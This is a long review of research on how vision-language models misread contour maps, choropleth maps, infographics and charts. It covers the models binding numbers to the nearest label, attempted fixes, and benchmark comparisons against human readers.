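Luna got 29 of the 140 conflict questions right (21%), whereas guessing would get 70 right on average, with a standard deviation of about six. As with the reversed colours, a score so far below chance points to a false cue rather than guessing or confusion, which makes it more damning than 50% would have been. Each question has only two options, and the wrong one always follows from the nearest number.

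Unfinished replies could also push a score below 50%, because they count as wrong. Qwen3.8 27B gave no final answer to 32 of its conflict questions, but it was right on fewer than a third of those it did answer. For the same reason, Kawakatsu and colleagues report a second measure that leaves such replies out:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the model says "higher" when that is true, F is how often it says so when it is false, and z converts each rate to standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the answers are unrelated to the truth, and a negative d′ means they tend to be the opposite of it. Luna's d′ was 1.86 on the control items and −2.08 on the conflict items.

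In a post hoc count, nine of the 12 open and GPT models scored below chance on conflict items. Sol and the Claude models did not, so the evidence about them comes from comparing their conflict and control results. Sol answered 57 questions correctly in the control version but incorrectly in the conflict version, and one the other way round. For Opus, the counts were 70 and two. Opus's 48% on conflict items could mean that it followed the near number about half the time, or that it guessed whenever the right number was far away.

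Kawakatsu and colleagues call a significant drop from control to conflict items "nearest-label binding", a term they intend to describe a model's behavior, not its internal mechanism. Seven of the ten open models showed it. Two others did too badly on the control items for the test to be conclusive, and Molmo2-O 7B's drop wasn't significant. One prediction, fixed in advance, was that at least two thirds of the open models would show both a significant drop and a clearly negative d′ on conflict items. It failed, because only six of ten did. Leaving out the two inconclusive models gives six of eight, which would meet the threshold, but that choice was made after the results were in.

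### Misread digits, broken lines, small print or a vague question

A model could fail the conflict items because it misreads the number far from A. To check, Kawakatsu and colleagues showed the open models the same plots and asked only for the two printed values. On the conflict plots, the models read the far number correctly 76% to 94% of the time, and the near one no better. A post hoc analysis included only items where a model had read both numbers correctly in both versions. The drop in accuracy remained significant in seven of the eight models for which the test could be conclusive, and Mistral-Small-3.2 24B's accuracy still fell from 77% to 30%.

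Gaps in the contour lines may have caused the drop. Each number sat in a white box that covered the line beneath it, so moving the numbers also moved the gaps, and a gap near A could make A's ring harder to follow. A second version of the plots made the gaps identical in both conditions by adding an empty white box wherever the other condition had a number. Both GPT models still showed the drop, as did five of the seven open models that had shown it before. The results for the other two were inconclusive.

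Low resolution is a more serious rival, at least for the commercial models. The open models kept their drop when the whole image was twice as large and when they saw only a magnified crop of the area around A. The larger models gained a good deal from both, as their accuracy on conflict items shows, in percent:

| Model | Original | Twice the size | Three times the size | Magnified crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
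| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 | 84 | 81 | 99 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 75 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 63 | 67 | 81 |

Sol's error disappeared in the crop, where it got every control item and all but one of the conflict items right. Both Claude models still did significantly worse on the cropped conflict items than on the controls. Opus missed 26 conflict items whose control versions it answered correctly, and Fable missed ten. Neither model answered a conflict item correctly but missed its control version. Luna also still did worse on the conflict items.

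Doubling the image removed well over half of Sol's drop, so small print explains much of Sol's error. Tripling the image, which matches the crop's magnification, brought no further gain, so small print doesn't seem to explain the rest. The crop keeps both numbers but removes the lines far from A, and it may have helped by leaving fewer lines to sort through. The enlarged runs of Sol and the Claude models were all post hoc, as were the Claude crops.

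The question itself might mislead models, because maps print spot heights next to summits and a model could reasonably take a number beside A as the height of A. Kawakatsu and colleagues therefore reworded the question to tell the model to find the innermost closed line around A and the next line outward. The drop persisted in seven of the eight models that had a significant one in that run. Mistral-Small's shrank from 31 points to 11, so the original wording probably caused part of its drop.

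In another version, models had to report the value on the innermost closed line before answering. On conflict items, most models instead reported the nearest number, which belonged to another line, in 49% to 71% of cases. This version measures the error directly, since a model that reports the wrong line's value has failed to bind the number to its line, whatever it then concludes about peaks and pits.

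The models can do the remaining reasoning once they know which number belongs to which line. On 60 pairs of maps drawn from real terrain, Gemma-4 31B's accuracy was 84% from the picture alone. Adding a sentence that gave the values of A's own ring and the next ring outward raised it to 100%, and raised Mistral-Small's from 66% to 93%. The answer can be worked out from that sentence without the map, but a sentence that listed the two numbers nearest A without saying which lines they belonged to did not help Gemma, whose accuracy was then 78%.

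### Slipping to the next line, or pulled by the closer number?

The conflict items both move the wrong number closer to A and move the right one farther away. They also always put the wrong number on the adjacent ring. A model might follow A's ring correctly at first, then slip onto the adjacent one before it reaches the number.

There is good evidence that models jump from the line they are following to a nearby one. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models to follow a wire and list the coloured dots along it. None of the wires crossed, but the best model completed only 76.7% of the traces, and jumps to a nearby wire made up 40% to 54% of the errors. On a tightly wound spiral, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, while people's accuracy barely changed.

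Kawakatsu and colleagues ran a post hoc experiment on six open models to separate errors caused by slipping to the adjacent line from errors caused by a nearby number. They kept the right number about 120 pixels from A and moved the wrong one in steps, from half that distance to one and a half times it. The wrong number was on the next ring outward in some plots and two rings outward in others. If slipping to the adjacent line were the only cause, the wrong number should cause far fewer errors when it is two rings away, and its distance from A should matter little.

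In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and ring, accuracy rose as the wrong number moved farther away. It rose about as steeply when that number was two rings out. Qwen3.8 27B's accuracy rose from 20% to 62%.

Accuracy changed gradually with distance, and never exceeded 64% even when the correct number was the closer of the two. A model that strictly took the nearest number would have switched abruptly from wrong to right once the correct number became closer, so "nearest" is a slightly misleading name for the rule. Close numbers seem to influence the models more than distant ones, and at 120 pixels even the correct number may be too far away to help much.

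Closeness misleads models in other kinds of picture too, though the evidence is less controlled because neither of the studies below moved a label while keeping everything else fixed, as TerraArt does. *ERUnderstand* (Ansari, Esmaeilkhani and colleagues, 2026) had models reconstruct database diagrams, in which lines connect related boxes. The models tended to invent links between nearby boxes and to miss real links between distant ones. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs with several objects of one kind. When a model gave an object the colour of another one, the colour came from an immediate neighbour about 80% of the time, but picking another object at random would already hit a neighbour roughly 60% of the time, because most of the groups had only three objects.

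### Weather charts, scatter plots and real terrain

The same exchange of positions lowered accuracy on other figures. Kawakatsu and colleagues counted only open models that had shown the drop on the original plots and did well enough on the new control items:

| Figure | What the wrong label belongs to | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Contour plot | A closed line that does not go around A | 5 of 6 |
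| Weather chart of air pressure | The neighbouring pressure line | 4 of 5 |
| Scatter plot with named groups | Another group of points | 7 of 7 |
| Contour map of Japanese terrain | A neighbouring index contour | 5 of 5 |

The scatter plots are weaker evidence than the count suggests. The model has to say which of two groups a point belongs to, and the wrong name printed near the point is also one of the two answers, so the model may choose it just because it stands out. When a meaningless three-letter code replaced that name, only four models had a significant drop. On line charts the same change removed the drop in every model, so Kawakatsu and colleagues don't count line charts as evidence.

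Mapmakers often draw a thin line from a label to its feature when the two are apart. On the scatter plots, neither these lines nor a shaded box around each label and part of its group fixed the error. Those cues show which group a label names, but not which group the point belongs to. On line charts, printing each name in the colour of its line brought most models close to a perfect score with either label placement.

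The terrain maps use elevation data from Japan's national mapping agency. In one test, Kawakatsu and colleagues drew a trail across each map and asked whether it crossed the index contour of a given height. Each map had two versions, which differed only in whether the number near the trail belonged to the index contour the trail crossed or to the adjacent one. When the number belonged to the adjacent contour, accuracy fell significantly in seven of the ten open models, by 11 to 46 percentage points. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy fell from 83% to 37%. The researchers didn't run this test on the commercial models.

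All of these maps were built so that the nearest number belonged to another line. To see how often this occurs naturally, Kawakatsu and colleagues drew contour maps of 400 random areas of Japan in Matplotlib, a common plotting library, and let the software place the numbers. They then picked 10,000 random points, of which 6,277 lay inside at least one labelled ring. At 78% of those 6,277 points, the nearest number belonged to a line other than the innermost labelled ring around the point.

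The nearest number was on the next labelled ring outward, as in the main test, at only 5.6% of the points. In the other cases, it was on a ring further out or on a line that didn't enclose the point.

Points where the nearest number belongs to another line can be common without causing many errors. The ten open models answered questions about 120 natural points where the nearest number was on the wrong line and 120 where it was not, and only one model did significantly worse on the first group. Their accuracy was between 25% and 62%, so for most of them it had little room to fall. It is still unknown how much this error harms people who use models to read ordinary contour maps.

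### Eleven attempts to help

Kawakatsu and colleagues tried 11 ways of helping the open models without retraining them. Two were the enlarged image and the crop. Five changed the prompt:

- a reminder that a number gives the value of the line it sits on
- a request to describe each label and its line before answering
- three worked examples
- a step-by-step procedure
- an instruction to check the order of the two values

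The other four were tools that the model could call up to eight times. One zoomed in, one listed the printed numbers with their positions, and one ran code. The last, an oracle, returned the value of the innermost labelled ring around any point the model chose.

None of the 11 methods removed the drop in any model. To count as removing it, a method had to raise conflict accuracy significantly and leave a drop that was less than half as large and no longer significant. The evidence is less certain for the code tool, which left the drop in place in two models but had an undecided result in the other three. Models using tools often ran out of calls before reaching an answer.

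Worked examples made most models better at the wrong method. Gemma-4 31B rose from 73% to 90% on control items but fell from 29% to 25% on conflict items, and the drop from control to conflict items grew in six of the seven models. The examples apparently taught the models how to get an answer from two values, but not how to match the values to the lines.

The oracle should have made the picture almost unnecessary. It raised Qwen3.8 27B's accuracy on conflict items from 21% to 57%, but that was still 16 points below its accuracy on control items. Part of the problem was that Gemma rarely queried the right place. Its first query was close to A on only 41 of 280 items, compared with 270 for Qwen. Yet even when the oracle had returned the right value, Gemma was correct on 71% of control items and 48% of conflict items, and Qwen on 77% and 63%. These last figures are post hoc and were not tested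 for significance, but they suggest that the models sometimes answered with the number beside A even after the oracle had given them the right one.

Of these 11 methods, only the enlarged images and the crop were tested on Sol and the Claude models, so it is unknown whether a plain reminder would help them.

### Training on one kind of figure

Retraining did work, within narrow limits. Kawakatsu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models with LoRA, the light form of training that Sun and colleagues used on choropleth maps, on 20,000 new contour plots. One version of each model learned from the answers alone. The other learned from answers that first named the two rings and said which of them carried the near number. The table gives the drop from control to conflict, in percentage points:

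| Model | Training | Contour plots | Weather charts | Scatter plots | Terrain maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | None | 36 | 8 | 40 | 19 |
| | Answers only | 0 | −1 | 38 | 30 |
| | Answers with the rings named | 5 | 1 | 42 | 30 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | None | 23 | 10 | 34 | 20 |
| | Answers only | −4 | 4 | 16 | 11 |
| | Answers with the rings named | −1 | 7 | 38 | 13 |

On contour plots, the drop disappeared in three of the four runs and shrank to five points in the fourth. With the rings named, GLM's control accuracy also rose from 56% to 97%, so it hadn't become worse at everything.

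Little of this carried over to figures the models weren't trained on. Every fine-tuned model still had a significant drop on scatter plots and terrain maps, and the only significant improvement was GLM's on scatter plots after training on answers alone. We can't learn much from the weather charts, because the drop there was small to begin with. Training that spelled out which number belonged to which ring transferred no better than training on answers alone. If the models had learned to follow a line to its number, they should have improved on terrain maps, which also have numbered contour lines.

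### Where the wrong answer appears inside the model

Kawakatsu and colleagues also looked for the error in three open models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text and images. They fed each model its own earlier reasoning and trained simple classifiers on the resulting hidden states to predict either the correct answer or the answer that follows from the nearest number. This analysis replaced an earlier version that had failed a validity check.

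Just before the model answered a conflict item, the classifiers could not predict the correct answer better than chance at any layer. They could predict the nearest-number answer, and their best accuracy was 68% to 76%, depending on the model. This is unsurprising, because these models usually go on to give that answer, but it is evidence against the idea that a model works out the right answer and then fails to say it.

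In two of the three models, the classifiers predicted the nearest-number answer more accurately as the model wrote the first sentence of reasoning that connected the near number to A. These models apparently settled on the wrong ring while writing, though the analysis can't establish why. In a post hoc check of the image tokens, before any text, the classifiers predicted the correct answer on conflict items with at most 59% accuracy, about as well as on control items. When Kawakatsu and colleagues tested the nearest-number answer on both kinds of item together, accuracy reached 86% in Gemma-4 31B but no more than 62% in the two Qwen models. Gemma's image tokens therefore carried a good deal of information about the nearest-number answer before the model wrote anything.

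## Questions about neighbours, clusters and trends

To answer the contour question, a model only had to infer a peak or a pit from two neighbouring lines. Other map questions involve many regions at once, such as whether high values form a cluster or in which direction values rise across the map. Wei and colleagues built ChoroplethMap-Bench to test such questions and to find out whether a map still helps a model that can read the underlying data directly.

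The benchmark has 2,400 maps, each a clipping of 15 to 40 districts from the same four countries that Sun and colleagues used. Random two-letter codes replace the names, and the values, though drawn from real US statistics, have nothing to do with the places. Half the maps use four colour classes and half use a continuous colour scale. Every map has one multiple-choice question from each of five groups, 12,000 in all:

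| Group | What the questions ask about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | The class of a region, or the region in a class | Which class is QF in? |
| Direction and adjacency | Where two regions lie, or whether they touch | In which direction is MT from QF? |
| Comparison | The values of two regions | Is QF higher than, lower than or equal to MT? |
| Ranking | The highest or lowest region on the map or among a region's neighbours | Which of QF's neighbours has the highest value? |
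| Patterns | Clusters, trends and rings | How many clusters are there? |

### How the patterns are made

A quarter of the maps have values scattered at random. The others have one of three patterns:

- **Clusters.** The program picks one or two starting regions and adds neighbours until each forms a compact group. The group gets the highest or lowest values, and the regions around it get middling ones. A question might be "Does QF belong to a cluster?"
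- **Trends.** The program picks one of four directions and makes the values change steadily along it. A question might be "In which direction do the values rise?"
- **Rings.** The program picks one or two regions near the middle of the map and draws circles around them. Regions in the ring get values at one extreme, and the core gets the opposite extreme. A question might be "Which of these regions is on or inside the ring?"

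For a trend at angle θ, the program gives a region with its centre at (x, y) the position

p = x cos θ + y sin θ

On a map with classes, it then sorts the regions by p and divides the list into four equal parts, one for each class. At 0°, p equals x, so on a map of 20 regions the five furthest west are in one extreme class and the five furthest east are in the other.

### Scores from the map alone

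These are some of the results, in percent, when the models saw only the map. Guessing would score 27.6% overall.

| Reader | All | Lookup | Direction and adjacency | Comparison | Ranking | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.3 | 63.6 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 73.7 | 62.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.1 | 56.5 | 85.4 | 57.3 | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.1 | 41.3 | 60.2 | 41.7 | 44.5 | 48.1 |
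| GPT-5.5 | 44.5 | 42.8 | 57.6 | 42.8 | 38.6 | 40.9 |
| People | 92.9 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 97.5 | 93.2 |

The people were four geographic information science students, who answered the questions for 600 of the maps. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest of the 22 models both overall and on patterns, where its 62.6% was about 31 points below the students' score.

Kimi K2.5 scored 85.4% on direction and adjacency, much closer to the students. These questions don't involve values, so a model can ignore the colours and the legend. It may not need the outlines either. Each code is printed at the centre of its region, so the positions of two codes are usually enough to tell the direction between their regions. Regions whose codes are close together also usually share a border. A conflict item for this shortcut would have a thin strip of a third region between two close codes, but the benchmark has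 no items designed that way. Kimi's score is therefore good evidence that it can locate labels on a map, but weaker evidence that it follows borders.

### The map, the data or both

Wei and colleagues also asked the same questions while giving the model a GeoJSON file, either instead of the map or alongside it. This text file lists each region's code, outline coordinates and value.

| Model | Questions | Map | Data | Both |
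|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Lookup | 42.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| | Direction and adjacency | 57.6 | 62.3 | 65.4 |
| | Patterns | 40.9 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Lookup | 63.6 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| | Direction and adjacency | 82.5 | 62.7 | 68.3 |
| | Patterns | 62.6 | 61.8 | 69.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Lookup | 56.5 | 91.9 | 94.4 |
| | Direction and adjacency | 85.4 | 61.3 | 81.8 |
| | Patterns | 47.7 | 30.2 | 44.3 |

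GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on lookup when it had both the picture and the file, almost entirely because the file contains the answer. The file gives the value next to the region's code, and on maps with classes it also describes the class in words, so the model only has to find the code. It did just as well with the file alone, but with only the picture it was right less than half the time.

Twenty of the 22 models had their best overall score when given both the map and the data, and Wei and colleagues conclude that maps still help machines. The gain is clearest where the answer is hard to work out from coordinates. In one of their examples, a model given only the data estimated the centres of two regions from their outlines and got the direction between them wrong, but it could read the direction from the map.

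But adding the data can also make a model worse at questions it could answer from the map alone. Gemini's accuracy on direction and adjacency fell from 82.5% with the map alone to 68.3% with the map and the data, and 13 of the 22 models also did worse with both. They may have worked from the coordinates instead of using the map. A long block of text may also distract them. When Sun and colleagues gave three open models a map and a text list of values, which are irrelevant to direction and adjacency, accuracy on those questions fell from 68.8% to 63.8%.

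### Do models lack a view of the whole map?

Wei and colleagues conclude that models are good at looking up single regions but lack the "global vision" needed to recognise trends across a map. They cite Gemini, the best model, which scored near-perfectly on lookup but 69.1% on patterns. Gemini was given the data as text in both cases, so the comparison is between searching a text and recognising a pattern.

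The drop in scores from lookup to pattern questions mostly disappears when the models have only the map. It averaged about four points across the models, compared with about 30 when they had only the data. Gemini scored 63.6% on lookup and 62.6% on patterns, and GPT-5.5 scored 42.8% and 40.9%. Kimi dropped nine points, while Claude Opus 4.8 did better on patterns than on lookup.

The students are a useful comparison because they found lookup harder than patterns. Gemini scored 20 points below them on lookup and 31 below on patterns, which gives the conclusion some support. However, comparing two regions doesn't require a view of the whole map, and GPT-5.5 was about as far behind the students on that task (51 points) as on patterns (52). Claude was further behind on comparing two regions than on patterns.

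Sun and colleagues' study provides better evidence, because its maps were easier to read but the models still averaged 27 points lower on patterns than on lookup. Sun and colleagues also gave three open models the text list of values, a list of each region's centre and neighbours, or both. Accuracy on patterns stayed between 36% and 39% in all three cases. The list of centres and neighbours did help with direction and adjacency, so the models could use it to some extent.

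Misread colours and missed borders therefore can't be the main reason why these three models fail on patterns. The models may be unable to combine many regions into one picture, as Wei and colleagues believe, or they may apply a different definition of a cluster or a ring. The limit of 64 output tokens may also have left them no room to work out the answer. Counting clusters from a list of 40 regions takes many steps, and a person without notes might also fail.

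A high score wouldn't prove that a model has a view of the whole map either. On a map with a smooth trend, a model can find the direction by comparing the colours in opposite corners. A conflict item would test for this by giving those corners values that go against the trend in the rest of the map. A model may need only QF and its neighbours to check whether QF belongs to a cluster.

### Small pictures and short answers

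The test conditions probably lowered the models' scores. The prompt printed in the paper asks all five questions about a map at once and tells the model to reply with five letters and no explanation. As in Sun and colleagues' study, the 64-token limit applied to the models that the researchers ran themselves, and the paper doesn't state how much reasoning the others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude, could use. GPT-5.5 scored higher on the VLAT when it first wrote out a chart's values, which suggests that reasoning could matter a great deal.

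Wei and colleagues tried other prompts with Kimi. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered its score on the map alone from 63.1% to 56.9%. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning leads the model to read too much into ambiguous colours, but they added the phrase to a prompt that still asked for letters without explanation, so Kimi received contradictory instructions. Its score rose to 68.2% when it made a plan, produced three sets of answers and chose the best, though this used about five times as many tokens.

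The language of the prompt made nearly as much difference for Kimi, which scored 66.9% with English prompts and 63.1% with Chinese ones. English helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other model tested in both languages, by less than a point. Both models' headline scores are the same as their scores with Chinese prompts.

The maps were also small, at 640 by 640 pixels for up to 40 labelled regions, and may not have had a full legend. The paper's description of how they were drawn mentions a title, a north arrow and a "legend unit", but no key that pairs colours with values. The students' score of 83.7% on lookup suggests that the maps had some form of key, though on a map with four classes a reader could guess the class from the order of the shades.

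Sun and colleagues' maps, which came with the same types of question, were 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, and all of them had classes and a legend. Here are the scores on the smaller maps, followed by those on the larger ones:

| Reader | All | Lookup | Direction and adjacency | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.5 → 59.7 | 42.8 → 68.9 | 57.6 → 69.6 | 40.9 → 48.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.3 → 77.9 | 63.6 → 86.6 | 82.5 → 80.0 | 62.6 → 68.4 |
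| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.9 → 59.1 | 41.6 → 74.0 | 63.1 → 65.1 | 32.9 → 29.8 |
| People | 92.9 → 95.7 | 83.7 → 99.2 | 96.2 → 95.0 | 93.2 → 92.5 |

GPT-5.5 gained 15 points overall and 26 on lookup. The two student groups had different members, but their lookup scores also differ by 15 points, which suggests that the first set of maps was harder to read. GPT-5.5's 44.5% is therefore a poor measure of its spatial reasoning. On the smaller maps, GPT-5.5 scored below InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model.

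Several things differed between the two studies, so we can't tell from comparing them which mattered most, but picture size is a strong candidate. When Sun and colleagues shrank their own maps to 600 by 600 pixels, InternVL3.5-8B fell from 59.1% to 35.8%. That is lower than its 46.9% on the maps drawn at 640 pixels, perhaps because shrinking a finished map also shrinks its labels.

Scores on pattern questions changed much less than scores on lookup questions, and InternVL3.5-8B's pattern score fell slightly. Clearer maps help models read individual regions, but so far they have helped little with questions that combine many regions.

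### Real American places

To see whether knowledge of geography affects the scores, Wei and colleagues used the same method to make another set of maps, with real US administrative units and their real names. With only the map, Kimi's score rose from 63.1% to 71.9% and InternVL3.5-8B's from 46.9% to 52.7%. With only the data, Kimi's score rose from 67.2% to 76.2%, while InternVL3.5-8B's hardly changed. Wei and colleagues suggest that Kimi has more knowledge of well-known American regions.

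The program still assigned the values, so remembered statistics can't explain the gain. Knowing where places are could help a model with questions about direction and adjacency, as it could with the MAPWise questions about states that border Canada. If Kimi used this knowledge, most of the gain should be on direction and adjacency, with much less on lookup, but the paper reports only overall scores for this test.

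The American maps may also have been easier. Real names are more distinctive than two-letter codes, and the regions may have had different sizes and simpler shapes. Kimi improved even without a picture, so clearer labels can't be the whole explanation, but simpler data could be. A cleaner test would keep the American outlines and values and change only the names, first to codes and then to the names of other places.

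### Real maps that need several steps

Synthetic maps let researchers control what a model sees, but they leave out much of what makes real maps difficult. For *FRIEDA* (2025), Pyo, Jiao and colleagues wrote 500 questions about maps in 210 public documents from 32 countries, including geological reports, city plans and disaster assessments. The maps have their own symbols and scales, and their north arrows don't always point up. Nearly 60% of the questions require more than one map. One question is which of three sections of a levee a named police station is in. The reader has to find the station on one map and the sections on another.

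The answers are free text, which makes guessing harder than with multiple choice. GPT-4 and o3 drafted the questions, and two people with experience with geographic data checked or rewrote them. They removed questions that a model could answer by searching the web or without looking at the map. Three annotators then answered each question, which stayed in the set only if at least two agreed with the official answer.

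The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 38.2% right and GPT-5 got 37.2%, both with maximum reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 got 31.6%. People averaged 84.9%, a figure that the selection helped to keep high, since it removed questions on which the annotators disagreed with the official answer. Even so, the gap is too large for this to explain. These are the results by type of spatial relation, in percent:

| Relation | Questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
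|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 89 | 91.8 | 71.6 | 69.3 |
| One area within another | 115 | 88.1 | 35.3 | 28.5 |
| Same feature on two maps | 54 | 89.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| Shared border | 71 | 89.0 | 32.4 | 25.4 |
| Crossing or overlap | 80 | 85.5 | 28.8 | 31.3 |
| Distance | 91 | 78.3 | 25.3 | 27.5 |

Direction questions were again the easiest, but the scoring was generous. If the right answer was north, for example, the scorers also accepted north-east and north-west, so a random choice among eight directions would be right 37.5% of the time. The border scores are more informative. On real maps, the best models named the right neighbour only about a third of the time.

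One of these border questions asks which area lies along the western edge of Rezone Area 4 on a draft zoning map of Seattle. The answer is Area 6. Gemini found Area 4 and correctly saw that the neighbour was pink, but then made a binding error by matching pink to Area 5 in the legend. Claude answered correctly.

Pyo and colleagues classified Gemini's errors on questions where all three annotators had agreed. Misread legends made up 25.6% of the errors, failures to line up two maps 23.8%, and confused spatial relations, such as treating an area that only touches another as lying within it, 16.5%. When an answer contained several errors, they counted only the earliest. If Gemini misread the legend and then confused "touches" with "within", the answer counted only as a legend error, so the share of spatial errors is probably an underestimate.

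Combining maps may be less of an obstacle than these figures suggest. GPT-5 correctly answered 46.3% of the questions with several maps but only 23.8% of the questions with one map. The two sets contain different questions, so this doesn't mean that a second map helps. Adding irrelevant maps from the same document also made little difference. Gemini's score fell from 38.2% to 36.6%, and GPT-5's barely changed.

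Reasoning at length raised the accuracy of one small open model, Ovis2.5-9B, from 19.0% to 24.8%. The model got 60 questions right only with reasoning switched on. Nearly half of these were about compass directions on maps with north at the top, and only 5% depended on linking a symbol to the legend. Since the net gain was 29 questions, the model must also have got about 30 wrong that it had answered correctly without reasoning.

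FRIEDA has no conflict items, so it measures how often models fail on real maps without showing which cues they rely on. Its scores come from models released in 2025. Two newer benchmarks have higher scores, but they use different questions, so they can't show how much models have improved. In *MapVerse* (2026), models correctly answered 65% to 80% of yes-or-no questions about real maps, where guessing would get half, and did worse on counting, listing, ranking and reasoning. In *OmniMapBench* (2026), which has 2,096 questions ranging from simple perception to multi-step reasoning, the best result was 75.0%.

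## Infographics and charts answered from text or background knowledge

Pyo and colleagues could remove questions that a model could answer without looking at the map. This is harder with infographics, which combine pictures, charts, numbers and prose. Designers often state in a caption what they want readers to notice on a map, and the caption may be enough to answer a question about the map.

### An infographic with a small map

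Suppose the map of five regions appears in an infographic about a real country. The caption reads "Region C is the most crowded, with 240 people per square kilometre". A model asked which region has the highest population density can get the answer from the map, the caption or memory.

An experimenter can separate these routes by removing parts of the infographic or changing the data. The last two rows below use new data in which D has the highest density, so the right answer is D.

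| What the model receives | Answer from memory | Answer from the caption | Answer from the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole infographic | C | C | C |
| The question alone | C | – | – |
| The question and the printed text | C | C | – |
| New data, with map and caption both updated | C | D | D |
| New data on the map, with the caption deleted | C | – | D |

Changing the data prevents a model from answering from memory, but the model can still read the new answer in an updated caption. Only the last version requires the map, though not necessarily its legend. If the old caption stayed next to the new map, the two would contradict each other, so the question would have to specify which one to trust.

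Another test keeps all the printed words but shuffles their positions. If a model does just as well, it wasn't using the layout to work out which number belongs to which region.

As with the text-only questions in *MMGist*, a right answer without the picture doesn't show that the model ignores the picture when it has one.

### The printed answers in InfographicVQA

The older standard test, *InfographicVQA* (Mathew, Bagal and colleagues, 2021), has 30,035 questions about 5,485 infographics found through web searches. The average image contains about 218 words and numbers. According to *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document Visual Question Answering* (2021), the organisers of an earlier contest had noticed that most of the leading systems extracted a document's text and then ignored the image, so they included fewer purely textual questions in the infographics task.

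Even so, nearly 70% of the answers in the validation and test sets appear word for word in the image. A reader still has to know which of the printed words to choose, as with the "C" on the five-region map. The best model on the test set used the words and their positions but no visual features, and got 19.7% right. With visual features added, the best score was 19.2%, while people scored 95.7%. Mathew and colleagues blame the software that supplied those features, which was made for photographs and ordinary documents and found few objects in infographics. The result is therefore better evidence about the models of 2021 than about whether the questions need pictures.

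In *DISCO*, Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues (2026) used text-recognition software to transcribe the infographics for 500 of the questions and gave GPT-5-mini only the transcripts. Its replies contained the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.5% when it saw the images.

Benkirane and colleagues conclude that visual structure matters for infographics, but the difference is only about 15 questions and the scoring may explain it. A reply counted as right if the correct answer appeared anywhere in it, and replies based on images were wordier than those based on transcripts. Only 10.2% of the image-based replies matched the answer exactly, compared with 51.5% of the transcript-based ones. A wordy reply is more likely to contain a short answer such as "2" by chance, and numbers are the most common answers in InfographicVQA.

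Transcription errors lower the score, so it may also understate how much can be answered from the words alone. GPT-5-mini scored only 36.8% and 34.5% on transcripts from two other text-recognition programs.

However, some of the 75.4% could come from memory, since the infographics came from the public web and the dataset dates from 2021. Asking the questions with neither image nor transcript would measure this, and shuffling the transcripts would show how much word order matters. Neither team ran either test, and I know of no other InfographicVQA results without images or with shuffled layouts.

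### Charts with printed values

ChartQA, the set of questions about real charts that Zhang and colleagues used to check their training, has the same weakness. Mukherjee and Ren (2025) report in *EncQA* that one researcher reviewed 1,250 ChartQA test questions by hand and judged that 81% could be answered from text in the chart. For instance, many of the charts print a number on every bar, so a model can compare the numbers and ignore the bars.

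Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *ChartMuseum* by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ChartQA. They had the model copy out all the text in each chart without seeing the question, and told it not to estimate values that the chart didn't print. It then answered from these notes and got 74.1% right, compared with 87.4% when it saw the charts.

ChartMuseum's own questions are much harder to answer this way. Claude scored 61.3% with the charts but 15.2% from its notes alone. Researchers wrote the 1,162 questions without help from a language model, using charts from 184 websites.

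The writers also labelled each question by the kind of reasoning it needs. A text question mainly requires reading and reasoning about printed words and numbers, while a visual question is easiest to answer by looking, for example by comparing areas or following a line. Other questions need both or allow either. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Text questions | Visual questions |
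|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.6 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.9 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.3 | 30.4 |

People answered 56 of a sample of 57 visual questions correctly, which suggests that the models' trouble with them wasn't simply a matter of difficulty. Poor arithmetic and misread text were rarely the cause either. Tang and colleagues examined 50 errors each by Claude and Gemini on questions that weren't purely textual, and found errors in textual reasoning in only 6% of Claude's and 2% of Gemini's. Sometimes a model estimated exact values for objects that it only needed to compare by eye, and got the estimates wrong.

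### Memorised images, recalled facts and the wording of the question

A model that answers without using the picture or its text may be relying on remembered facts or on hints in the question. In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these shortcuts separately, along with a third, recognising a familiar image. They deliberately used diagrams from Wikipedia, which models have probably seen in training. The test set has 1,500 of them, including bar charts, line graphs and scientific figures.

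Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote out each diagram's content as simple facts that link two things by a relation, such as "region C – borders – region B". It also wrote four kinds of multiple-choice question, which ask about the diagram's parts, how the parts relate, what background knowledge applies and what follows from the diagram. Models then received the original diagram, a plain drawing of the facts as a network, or the facts as sentences.

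Fifteen open models from seven families took the test, including versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.6. Their average scores, in percent, were:

| What the model receives | Parts | Relations | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | 80.6 | 85.8 | 87.7 | 85.7 |
| Network drawing | 76.1 | 84.2 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| Sentences | 89.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.1 |

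The models did about two points better on the original diagrams than on the network drawings, mostly because of questions about parts, where the difference was 4.5 points. Chi and colleagues expected the drawings to be easier because they are cleaner, so they take this as a sign that the models had memorised some of the originals, though they call the effect slight. But the comparison can't rule out that a network of labels and arrows is harder to read than a well-designed diagram.

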